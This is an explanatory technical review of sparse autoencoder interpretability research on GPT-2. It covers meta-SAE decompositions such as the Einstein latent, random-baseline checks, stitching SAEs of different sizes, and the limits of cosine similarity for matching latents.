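The choice of control has changed conclusions about GPT-2 before. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) measured how much perturbing the model's activations in different directions changes its predictions. SAE reconstruction errors had seemed to change the predictions far more than random perturbations did, but they no longer looked abnormal against a better baseline of random directions.

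In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how covariance affects ordinary SAEs. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with decoder directions fixed at random values, so that only the rest of the SAE could learn. The SAE explained 43% of the variance of the activations when the random directions were evenly spread, and 57% when they matched the activations' covariance. A fully trained SAE explained 85%. These figures aren't comparable with the 55% for the meta-SAE, because these SAEs had 73,728 latents, with 160 active at a time, but they show that covariance alone can raise a random dictionary's score by about a third.

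Even a high score wouldn't prove that the meta-latents are the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all the designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, and BatchTopK and two other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

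The meta-SAE is a BatchTopK SAE, so this is a reason for caution. But its task may be easier, because it has three meta-latents per dimension, compared with 32 latents per dimension in the synthetic test. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier synthetic studies, which used about two per dimension, set a simpler recovery problem. The tendency to find common features first probably carries over to the meta-SAE, and the decomposition of the Einstein latent likely includes an example.

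### Einstein in full

The latent for references to Albert Einstein has six active meta-latents, two more than average. Bussmann and colleagues report each meta-latent's activation. The last column gives the square of that activation, which would be the meta-latent's share of the latent's squared length if the meta-latents had length 1 and were at right angles to each other.

| Meta-latent | Activation | Share of squared length |
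|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 9.6% |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Total | | 36.9% |

On these assumptions, and ignoring the constant vector $b$, the six parts account for about 37% of the Einstein latent. The true share could be higher if the meta-latents overlap slightly. With an average cosine similarity of 0.1, the same activations would give a reconstruction with about 55% of the squared length, matching the average for the whole dictionary. The science and astronomy meta-latents might well overlap by that much or more.

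The largest of the six meta-latents accounts for only about a tenth of the squared length of Einstein's decoder direction, and the six link Einstein to quite different groups of latents. One would expect this pattern from composition. It doesn't fit a dictionary made up of simple families, where one meta-latent would account for most of a latent's direction.

Bussmann and colleagues point out that "electricity and energy" in the list does not describe Einstein's main work well, since that was on relativity and quantum mechanics, which they explain are rarer subjects. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 directions, so it has to use ones that help to rebuild many latents, and it describes Einstein with the nearest common topic. Meta-latents are therefore likely to be biased towards general subjects, whatever the real parts of a latent are.

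The authors also remark that Einstein is "greater than the sum of his meta-latents". They suggest that the remainder could be unique to Einstein or could itself be decomposable. The six descriptions would suit Johann Encke, a German astronomer with a comet named after him, about equally well, so something else must distinguish Einstein from similar people. The remainder could contain Einstein's identity, along with subjects such as relativity that are too rare to have a meta-latent. It could also contain errors that the primary SAE made when it learned the direction.

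This limits what the example can show about atomicity. If a latent were only a sum of simpler parts, it could be deleted from the dictionary without losing anything. The Einstein latent has recognisable parts, but between 45% and 63% of its squared length, depending on the overlap, is outside them. The result supports describing Einstein as partly "German scientist", but not as just "a famous German scientist whose name starts with E".

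Bussmann and colleagues attribute the parts of the Einstein latent to the same sparsity incentive that produces feature absorption. Science, fame and Germany always come with Einstein, so the sparsest code has one latent that adds all of them at once. As with the "lion" latent, this doesn't mean that the model builds its concept of Einstein out of those parts.

### Less tidy examples

The Einstein decomposition is an appealing example, and the authors describe some of the others they link to as slightly cherry-picked. The post also gives two decompositions of latents chosen at random.

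One of these latents responds to phrases such as "parted ways" and "parted company". Its five meta-latents are:

- words about ending or stopping (0.35)
- phrases such as "square off" and "iron out" (0.27)
- words related to "part", "portion" and "piece" (0.27)
- words about crossings or boundaries (0.23)
- terms for collaboration (0.18)

Ending and collaboration make sense, since people who part ways stop working together. The link to "portion" and "piece" probably comes from the word's spelling or history, because "parted" in this sense has little to do with pieces. The authors think the meta-latent for boundaries may help the model predict "ways" as the next word, since that meta-latent seems to be related to words such as "path" and "road". A latent writes its decoder direction into the residual stream for later layers to use, so some parts of that direction should concern what comes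 next in the text rather than what the current word means.

The other random latent responds to descriptions such as "sheet of", "wall of" and "line of". Three of its five meta-latents are for phrases with "of": one for collections, one for quantities and one for "of" and "with" together. The fourth is for physical attributes. The fifth is for user prompts with "to", which has no obvious connection. Three versions of "of" look less like separate parts than like one part that the meta-SAE has split, much as ordinary SAEs split base64. (The post lists exactly the same five activations for this latent as for "parted", so one of the two lists may be a copying error. Either list would account for about 35% of the squared length under the assumptions used for Einstein.)

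Leask and colleagues add two further examples. Their latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and "activities & actions". The R, like Einstein's capital E, may come from absorption. Their latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last presumably because Google, which develops Android, is based in Mountain View. A person asked to break down these concepts would be unlikely to list Californian cities for Android, or to choose Ireland over New Zealand for rugby. The meta-SAE may have found associations in the model that people wouldn't think of, or the descriptions of the meta-latents may be too narrow. For example, a direction labelled "Ireland" might stand for a larger group of countries that play rugby.

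Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The most frequent one is active on 2% of all latents, or nearly 1,000, while the average meta-latent is active on about 85. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly. If so, it reduces the reconstruction error but isn't a meaningful component of the latents it helps reconstruct. Bussmann and colleagues don't report how many other meta-latents are like this.

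### Matching parts to latents

A few examples can't show how well the method works across 49,152 latents, so Leask and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. The model first wrote an explanation of each latent based on passages that activate it to varying degrees. To explain a meta-latent, the researchers gave the model the explanations of all the latents that use it, along with some of the passages that activate those latents most. The model then described what the latents had in common.

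The test is a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o-mini receives the explanations of all the meta-latents that are active on one latent, such as "science", "famous people" and "German". It also receives explanations of five latents, the correct one and four chosen at random, and has to pick the one that best fits the meta-latents. Across a random sample of 1,000 latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The sampling error is about 3 percentage points in either direction. The model would score 73% if it could work out the answer to about two thirds of the questions and picked at random on the rest.

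This is good evidence that the decompositions carry information about meaning. The meta-SAE grouped latents using only their decoder directions, whereas the explanations come from the text that activates the latents. If the groups were arbitrary, the explanations of the meta-latents would be vague or irrelevant, and the score should be much nearer to 20%.

But the test is easy in one respect, because four latents chosen at random from 49,152 will usually be about completely different subjects. "Science" alone would be enough to pick Einstein over latents for, say, cookery, baseball, semicolons and the word "although". It would be much harder to choose between Einstein and Thomas Edison, who has a separate latent in the primary SAE and would share several of Einstein's parts. A dictionary of simple families would also do well against random alternatives, since knowing the family is enough.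 The 73% therefore supports the claim that meta-latents capture the general subject of a latent, but gives little support to the stronger claim that the list of parts identifies the latent.

There is also some leakage, because GPT-4o-mini explained each of the latent's meta-latents from a group that includes the latent itself. This should make little difference for a meta-latent with 85 latents, but for one with only three or four, the explanation could repeat the answer almost word for word. Leaving the latent out of the group when explaining its meta-latents would remove the problem.

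### Random baselines for interpretability

Leask and colleagues describe the meta-latents as interpretable and monosemantic. Two later studies found that SAEs with random components, and SAEs trained on random networks, can get interpretability scores similar to those of ordinary SAEs. Such descriptions therefore call for caution when they rest on explanations written by a language model.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. For each of 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.50. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.90, and SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored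 0.88. The restricted SAEs also did nearly as well as the fully trained ones at detecting known concepts with a single latent, and equally well in a test of editing facts.

The result is a little less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that vector, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is a strong resemblance in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have similarities of around 0.02. The restricted SAEs could thus learn a fair amount about real features. Training also left their encoders unrestricted, and the encoder determines which passages activate a latent. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, though that is still more than one might expect from random detectors.

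Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model explained a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages matched each explanation. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random weights were similar. As a check, they also replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

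The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference with a one-layer model. GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, is near the small end of this range, so the problem may be less severe for it.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between random and trained models that did not show up in the scores. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain and predict, so it scores well even when the network has learned nothing.

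These findings weaken the argument that meta-latents are meaningful because GPT-4o-mini can describe them. Even a network that has learned very little could yield a description like "words starting with a capital E". The findings cast less doubt on the 73%, which depends on the decoder directions agreeing with the explanations of the latents. Random decoder directions would group the Einstein latent with unrelated latents, and explanations of those groups should be of little use.

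Still, it would be useful to repeat the test on a random version of GPT-2, by training a primary SAE on the random model, training a meta-SAE on that SAE's decoder directions, and asking the same multiple-choice questions. A random network still gives each token a consistent representation, so latents for the same word would probably have similar directions, and this might be enough for GPT-4o-mini to match many of them to their parts. Meta-latents such as "science" and "prominent figures" should be much harder to obtain, because nothing in a random network would place Einstein near other physicists. If GPT-4o-mini scored 50% on the random model's latents, for example, its 73% on the trained model's latents would be far less impressive.

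### Would ideal units decompose too?

A commenter on the post made a more basic objection. Even if an SAE had found ideal units, one could presumably still train a smaller meta-SAE on them and accept some error, as long as the data contained rare events or properties that could be discarded with little loss. The existence of a decomposition would therefore not show whether the units were atomic. The commenter added that one could likewise describe the latents of a larger ordinary SAE as "merely" compositions of latents from a smaller one, and asked for a mathematical statement of what the authors wanted from an ideal SAE.

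One of the authors replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. The author wasn't sure that such an SAE was possible, or even desirable. The author also accepted the point about smaller SAEs, and described the contribution as showing that latents can be decomposed, without claiming that meta-SAEs are the best tool for decomposing them.

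Training a meta-SAE always produces some decomposition, as the reader says. But if ideal units had unrelated directions, as assumed in the reply, the estimates for random directions suggest that the meta-SAE would explain only about 10% of the variance. It explained 55%, so the dictionary is not ideal in that sense.

The case is harder if the ideal units are related. A network may give similar directions to features that it uses in similar ways, even if none of them contains another. Suppose the dictionary had 2,304 families of about 21 latents each, and each latent's direction was the sum of a component shared by the family, with 55% of the squared length, and a component of its own, with 45%. A meta-SAE could learn the 2,304 shared components and explain 55% of the variance, as in the experiment. Whether these latents are atomic depends on the definition, since they share a component, but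 perhaps only because the network uses them in similar ways.

The activations can distinguish this case from real composition, although variance explained can't. In the example with families, each latent would have one meta-latent with an activation of about 0.74, and the others would add little. The Einstein latent's largest activation is 0.31, and the largest for the randomly chosen "parted" latent is 0.35, with several others nearly as large. A single level of families can't produce this pattern. Overlapping families could, if the Einstein latent belonged to separate families of scientists, Germans and famous people, but a latent that belongs to several families is very close to a composition in the paper's sense.

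Three latents with published activations are too few to generalise from. The meta-SAE's weights are public, so anyone could compute the largest meta-latent activation for every latent. The share of latents with one dominant meta-latent would show how much of the dictionary consists of families and how much consists of combinations.

Bussmann and colleagues do not claim that the meta-latents are atomic, and they note that meta-SAEs may learn common combinations, just as ordinary SAEs do. They also do not expect to reach the true atoms by repeatedly training meta-SAEs on meta-SAEs. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that one could only expect a larger loss. If each level kept about 55% of the variance of the level below, two levels would keep roughly 30% of the variance in the original directions, and three about 17%.

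## Stitching experiments: moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes

The idea for meta-SAEs came from an earlier experiment with ordinary SAEs. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) compared SAEs trained on the same activations and divided the larger SAE's latents into novel latents, which carry information the smaller SAE lacks, and reconstruction latents, which represent information it already has, but more sparsely. Leask and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and concluded from the novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. They also noticed that some reconstruction latents resembled more than one latent in the smaller SAE, and asked whether these reconstruction latents were combinations of the latents they resembled.

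### The stitching operation

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can build a new reconstruction from the terms of two SAEs. Let $A$ be the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set taken from the larger one. The stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{large}} + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

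Every latent keeps its own encoder weights and decoder direction. Each SAE also has a constant vector $b$, and the formula averages the two vectors, weighted by the number of latents taken from each SAE. The weighting hardly matters in practice. Leask and colleagues found that their SAEs' constant vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.997, and that exchanging them had a negligible effect on the error.

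The GPT-2 SAEs in this experiment use an L1 penalty and don't limit the number of active latents. Each latent's activation therefore depends only on the input and its own weights, so moving it to another SAE doesn't change which tokens it is active on. In a TopK SAE, adding a latent could turn another one off by pushing it out of the top $k$.

### Eight dictionary sizes

Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs in eight sizes, each twice as large as the one before, using the same text and sparsity penalty. The fourth column below is calculated from their error figures.

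| Latents | L0 | MSE | Fall in MSE from the previous size | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 11% | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 0.967–0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 5% | 0.980 |

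The last column measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means no loss in prediction, and 0 means predictions as poor as with an activation of all zeros. For the SAE with 49,152 latents, which the meta-SAE later decomposed, the table also gives a stricter score of 0.967, where 0 means predictions as poor as with the average activation.

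Larger SAEs have lower errors, but the table can't show why. They might represent things that the smaller ones miss, or describe the same things in finer detail. Stitching can distinguish these explanations one latent at a time.

### When does an extra latent help?

Bussmann and Leask's test is to add a single latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and see whether the MSE falls. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the smaller SAE's error on some input, and let the new latent have activation $f$ and direction $d$, with length 1. Ignoring the tiny change in the constant vector, the squared error changes by

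$$\|r - f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

Adding the latent reduces the error if, on average, the existing error contains more than half of what the latent adds. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs that part of the activation, $r \cdot d$ is close to zero and the latent increases the error by adding that part a second time.

As a shortcut, Bussmann and Leask classify latents by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. They compare each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar latent in the smaller one, and call it novel if the similarity is 0.7 or less and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary, since they chose it by looking at where the effect on the error tended to change sign, but note that it is close to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$.

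A simple case, worked out here as an illustration, suggests why the sign should change near that number. Suppose part of the activation is exactly $fd$, and the smaller SAE approximates it with one latent whose direction $u$ has similarity $c$ with $d$. The best activation for that latent is $fc$, which leaves an error of $f(d - cu)$. Adding the new latent then changes the squared error by

$$f^2 - 2f^2(1-c^2) = f^2(2c^2 - 1)$$

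This change in error is negative when $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$ and positive when $c$ is above it. The calculation assumes that the matching latent is active whenever the new one is. If it is active on only a share $p$ of those inputs, weighted by $f^2$, the average change is proportional to $2pc^2 - 1$. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 would still lower the error if its match were missing on more than about 22% of those inputs, weighted the same way. The decoder directions alone aren't enough to determine $p$.

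### From 768 latents to 1,536

Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest SAE to the smallest one, separately, with these results:

| Group | Highest similarity | Lower the error | Raise the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | above 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |
| All | | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of the effect for $628 + 598 = 1{,}226$ latents, or 80%. Predicting that every latent lowers the error would be right 59% of the time, so the threshold is useful but far from exact. The researchers chose the threshold using this same pair of SAEs, which probably inflates its accuracy a little.

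The mistakes are mostly in the reconstruction label. A latent labelled novel lowers the error 96% of the time, while a latent labelled reconstruction raises it only 68% of the time. Almost a third of all latents that lower the error are labelled reconstruction. The novel label is therefore fairly reliable, but a reconstruction latent may well contain something that the smaller SAE lacks.

By this threshold, 43% of the larger SAE's latents are novel. The post's introduction gives about 35%, without naming a pair of SAEs. That figure doesn't match the counts for this pair, but it may refer to another pair or an average.

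One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE are a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (0.35), one for "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.30), and one for "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.30). The smaller SAE has an MSE of 3.29 on tokens where the "make sure" latent is active, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's MSE also rises on these tokens, from 2.23 to 2.52, about half as much. Bussmann and Leask found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

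However, a novel latent need not be atomic. If the three closest matches for "make sure" were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 30% of its squared length. Under the same assumption, the Einstein latent's six meta-latents account for 37%. A meta-SAE could therefore decompose a latent that the stitching test classes as novel. Both results can be right, because the smaller SAE may have only some of the latent's parts.

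The novel latents are good evidence that the 768-latent SAE is incomplete, which is unsurprising for such a small dictionary. Incompleteness in small SAEs matters because, if large SAEs merge features, there may be no dictionary size that is both complete and atomic. The stitching counts provide little evidence about whether large SAEs do merge features.

### Swapping groups of latents

Reconstruction latents overlap with latents already in the smaller SAE, so adding them usually raises the error. Leask and colleagues instead replace the old latents with the new ones. To choose which latents to swap, they draw a graph with the smaller SAE's latents on one side and the larger SAE's on the other, and connect every pair with a similarity above the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit.

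The simplest group is a pair with one latent from each SAE, such as the two latents for the word "with", which have a similarity of 0.99. When a broad latent splits, the group contains one old latent and several new ones. If a new latent matches two old ones, all three belong to the same group, along with any other latents connected to them.

A group doesn't show what kind of split has occurred. A commenter on the post pointed out that three narrower latents could be alternatives in a hierarchy of concepts, with only one usually active at a time, or could describe a continuous space by being active together in varying proportions, as red, green and blue combine to make a colour. The commenter suggested distinguishing these cases by counting how often the narrower latents are active on the same token, which the graph of decoder directions doesn't record.

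By first adding all the novel latents and then swapping the groups, researchers can move gradually from one SAE to the next. For the smallest pair, one can piece together the stages from figures in the post:

| Stage | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SAE | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After adding novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| Larger SAE, after the swaps | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

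The novel latents lower the error by almost 10%, about half of the total improvement, but they add about 18 active latents per token. The swaps then reverse most of this increase in L0. Since about 18 of the larger SAE's 39.5 active latents are novel, only about 22 are reconstruction latents, compared with the 35 latents the smaller SAE used to represent roughly the same information. This is consistent with larger dictionaries being sparser because they use more specific latents, although it doesn't show how many of those latents are combinations.

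The sources conflict on how swaps affect reconstruction error. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, adding novel latents and swapping groups both improve reconstruction on average. According to the original post and a caption in the paper's appendix, swaps generally increase the MSE. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version, describes a "monotonically decreasing reconstruction error" along the whole path.

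The first two statements can both be true. For the smallest pair, the MSE still has to fall from about 2.45 to 2.22 after the novel latents are added, so the swaps must lower it in total. But most swaps could still raise it slightly if a few lower it a lot, and the appendix plot leaves out outliers. The order also matters, because some of the novel latents overlap with the old latents once added, and a swap can remove that overlap. The workshop version's claim is harder to reconcile with the others if it means that every swap lowers the error, but it would make sense as a description of the overall trend.

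### Frankenstein SAEs

If novel latents improve a small SAE, one could collect them from SAEs of many sizes and leave out the reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask called the result a Frankenstein SAE. They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding from each the latents whose similarity to every latent collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and left the encoder unchanged.

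Retraining was necessary because two latents that both pass the test can have a similarity of almost 0.7. As the SAE combines latents from more dictionary sizes, these overlaps accumulate and it adds too much of the shared directions. Most decoder directions changed little during retraining. Even a latent whose new direction had a similarity of only 0.73 with the old one promoted largely the same next words.

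A Frankenstein SAE with about 40,000 latents had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. Building it required training seven SAEs with a total of 97,536 latents, so it didn't save any training, but the final dictionary was less than half the size.

The drawback is a higher L0. A Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents had 109.7 active per token, compared with 43.9 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a higher L0 and a lower error. A commenter advised always comparing an SAE's error with that of others with the same L0. All eight ordinary SAEs used the same penalty and none has an L0 near 110, so that comparison is missing and the lower error is not evidence that stitching produces better SAEs.

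Bussmann and Leask reply that sparsity may matter only as a stand-in for interpretability. The encoder hasn't changed, so each latent is active on the same text as before and should be just as easy to interpret. That is a fair point about single latents, but someone who wants to understand what the model represents at one token would have to read about 110 descriptions, many of them overlapping, instead of 44.

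The same commenter also suggested that the most useful dictionary might combine latents from SAEs of several sizes, because an SAE of any one size has some latents that are split too finely and lacks others that are too rare for it to have learned. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later studied such combinations more formally. It shows that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to combining their latents, and tests two standard ways of doing so, bagging and boosting.

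### Latents with more than one match

Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents that were each highly similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. This doesn't fit the usual account of feature splitting, in which every narrow latent comes from one broad latent. They took this as a sign that the larger SAE had combined latents as well as splitting them.

In the blue-square example, if "blue" and "square" are at right angles, the latent for a blue square has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each, so it only just passes the threshold for both. A less equal mixture, such as 0.8 "blue" and 0.6 "square", would be connected only to "blue" and would look like an ordinary case of splitting.

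The graph cannot detect a latent made equally of three directions at right angles. The latent's similarity with each direction is 0.58, which is below the threshold, so it would be labelled novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Adding it would then raise the error, so such latents should mostly be among the 29 that are labelled novel but raise the error. That makes them rare in the smallest pair, though they could be more common in SAEs that have room for many combinations.

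A latent in the larger SAE might also match two latents in the smaller SAE simply because those two are similar and it lies between them. Leask and colleagues allow for this by calling the larger SAE's latents interpolations or compositions. The similarity between the two matched latents would help distinguish interpolation from composition, since it should be near zero for unrelated concepts such as "blue" and "square" and high for near-duplicates. The paper shows examples of connected groups but doesn't report these similarities or count the latents with several matches.

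So the multiple matches were a reason to investigate combinations, but weak evidence for them. A meta-SAE can represent a latent with several partial components at once, including ones with a similarity of 0.3, which the graph leaves out. It also learns its own components instead of relying on the smaller SAE's latents, although Leask and colleagues found that the two sets of directions resemble each other.

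### Other models and random seeds

Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The two SAEs had 16,384 and 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents with low similarity again tended to reduce the error, and the researchers could again move gradually between the two sizes. The effect changed sign at a similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.7.

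One possible reason is that several latents in the smaller SAE can together cover a direction. If three of them are at right angles to each other and each has a similarity of 0.4 with the new latent, they account for $3 \times 0.4^2 = 48\%$ of its squared length. By the same calculation as before, adding the new latent would then make almost no difference to the error. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has more of these partial matches than one with 768. Whatever the reason, no single threshold works for every pair of SAEs, so researchers have to measure the effect on the error for each pair before choosing one.

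Bussmann and Leask report similar results for Pythia-410M, using SAEs with 8,192 and 16,384 latents at layer 3, but they don't give the number of novel latents. They did not test SAEs for attention or MLP layers, or for much larger models.

Two SAEs might also differ because of chance in training, whatever their size. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072 latents that differed only in their random seed. On average, 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other. About 6% would therefore count as novel without any difference in size, compared with 43% for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents.

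This reassurance may not apply to larger SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared across seeds. Their SAE and model differ from the GPT-2 ones in many ways, but the result shows that a latent without a match isn't necessarily new. Each comparison between sizes therefore needs its own comparison between seeds. The 94% covers only one of the eight GPT-2 sizes.

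### How far to trust cosine similarity

Bricken and colleagues had compared latents by how they activate on text. Bussmann and Leask preferred decoder directions because comparing them takes less compute and they determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction. They found that the two measures agreed closely, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). But this figure covers only pairs with a similarity above 0.5 on both measures, so it excludes the pairs on which the measures disagree most.

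Comparing two latents by decoder direction can give the opposite answer to comparing them by activation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two small examples. In the first, a single feature varies in strength, and one latent is active when the feature is weak and another when it is strong. Both latents have the same decoder direction, but they are never active together. In the second, two latents are always active together at the same strength, but their decoder directions are at right angles. The reconstruction is exact in both examples, so a perfect SAE could contain either pair.

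Similar directions can also have opposite effects on the model's output. Suppose two latents have directions proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. A stitching test based on MSE would treat them as near-duplicates, because it measures reconstruction error rather than the effect on the model's output.

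Suvorikova and colleagues compared the measures on five SAEs that they trained on a tiny language model, changing only the random seed. About 1% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in another SAE when compared by decoder direction, while 29% to 31%, depending on the topic of the text, did when compared by activation. Each SAE had only 64 latents, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to GPT-2. Still, a researcher who relied on decoder directions here would conclude that almost every latent was unique to its SAE, and would miss many that respond to much the same tokens as a latent in another SAE.

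For splitting, though, the decoder similarity used by Leask and colleagues is more suitable than activation similarity. If a latent splits into four equally strong ones that keep its direction but are active on separate inputs, its activation similarity with each is only 0.5. Its decoder similarity with each is 1, which would correctly group all five.

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a graded comparison in place of a threshold. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and calculate the optimal way to redistribute the weight of one SAE's latents over those of another. In one example, two latents from different SAEs both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second latent's weight. So the second latent covers nearly everything the first one does and much more, which a single similarity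 score can't show.

Researchers could define the latents that are novel to a smaller SAE more directly, by their effect on the error, and keep cosine similarity for finding groups to swap. The formula for the change in error needs only the averages of $f^2$ and $f\,(r \cdot d)$, which researchers can compute for every latent in a single pass over the text. In the smallest GPT-2 pair, this definition would raise the number of novel latents from 657 to 909, or 59% of the larger dictionary.

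## Comparisons of meta-latents with the latents of smaller dictionaries

Science, Germany and famous people are broad concepts, and an ordinary SAE with a few thousand latents has latents for them too. If a meta-SAE learns the same directions as a small SAE, that supports Leask and colleagues' claim that latents in large SAEs are compositions of latents in smaller ones, and someone who already has a small SAE may not need a meta-SAE.

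### Einstein in a small dictionary

Bussmann and colleagues compared the six meta-latents of the Einstein latent with the six latents most similar to it in the GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents. The table below pairs them by meaning.

| Meta-latent | Activation | Latent in the 3,072-latent SAE | Cosine similarity with Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
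| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | (Economics, maths or physics) | 0.39 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | (Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations) | 0.29 |

Four of the six pairs have nearly the same description. The last two pairs, in brackets, combine the latents left over on each side and don't match. Even the matching pairs can differ in breadth. The small SAE's astronomy latent responds mostly to the Moon, Earth, planets and asteroids, while the meta-latent also covers latents for galaxies, black holes, astronauts and Star Wars.

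The meta-latents' activations may be lower than the small SAE latents' cosine similarities to the Einstein latent because the meta-latents overlap. When they overlap, each can have an activation below its own similarity to the Einstein latent, because the others already supply some of its direction. The lower activations therefore don't mean that the small SAE fits the Einstein latent better. If the four matching pairs had identical directions, an average similarity of about 0.06 between the meta-latents would explain the gap. By this rough calculation, the six meta-latents account for a little under half of the Einstein latent's squared length.

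The latents closest to Einstein within the 49,152-latent SAE itself include "physics" (0.50), famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) and Thomas Edison (0.47). Bussmann and colleagues point out that Edison is the same kind of thing as Einstein, whereas "scientist" could be a property of Einstein. High similarity alone therefore doesn't show that one latent is a component of another, and a smaller dictionary helps mainly because it has too few latents to include one for Edison.

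### Matching the directions

Many meta-latents have no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent SAE, which shows that the meta-SAE does more than copy individual decoder directions from its training data. These meta-latents often do have such a counterpart in the 3,072-latent SAE, and this is the main evidence that the meta-SAE learns much the same directions as a small SAE.

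Chance can't explain these matches, since 0.7 would be about seven standard deviations from zero even if the directions effectively filled only 100 dimensions. But "often" is vague, and the post and the paper plot the distribution of similarities without stating what percentage of meta-latents have a match above 0.7 in the small SAE. If 90% did, the two methods would be almost interchangeable, whereas if only 60% did, the meta-SAE would be learning many directions of its own. For comparison, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 between two ordinary SAEs with different random seeds.

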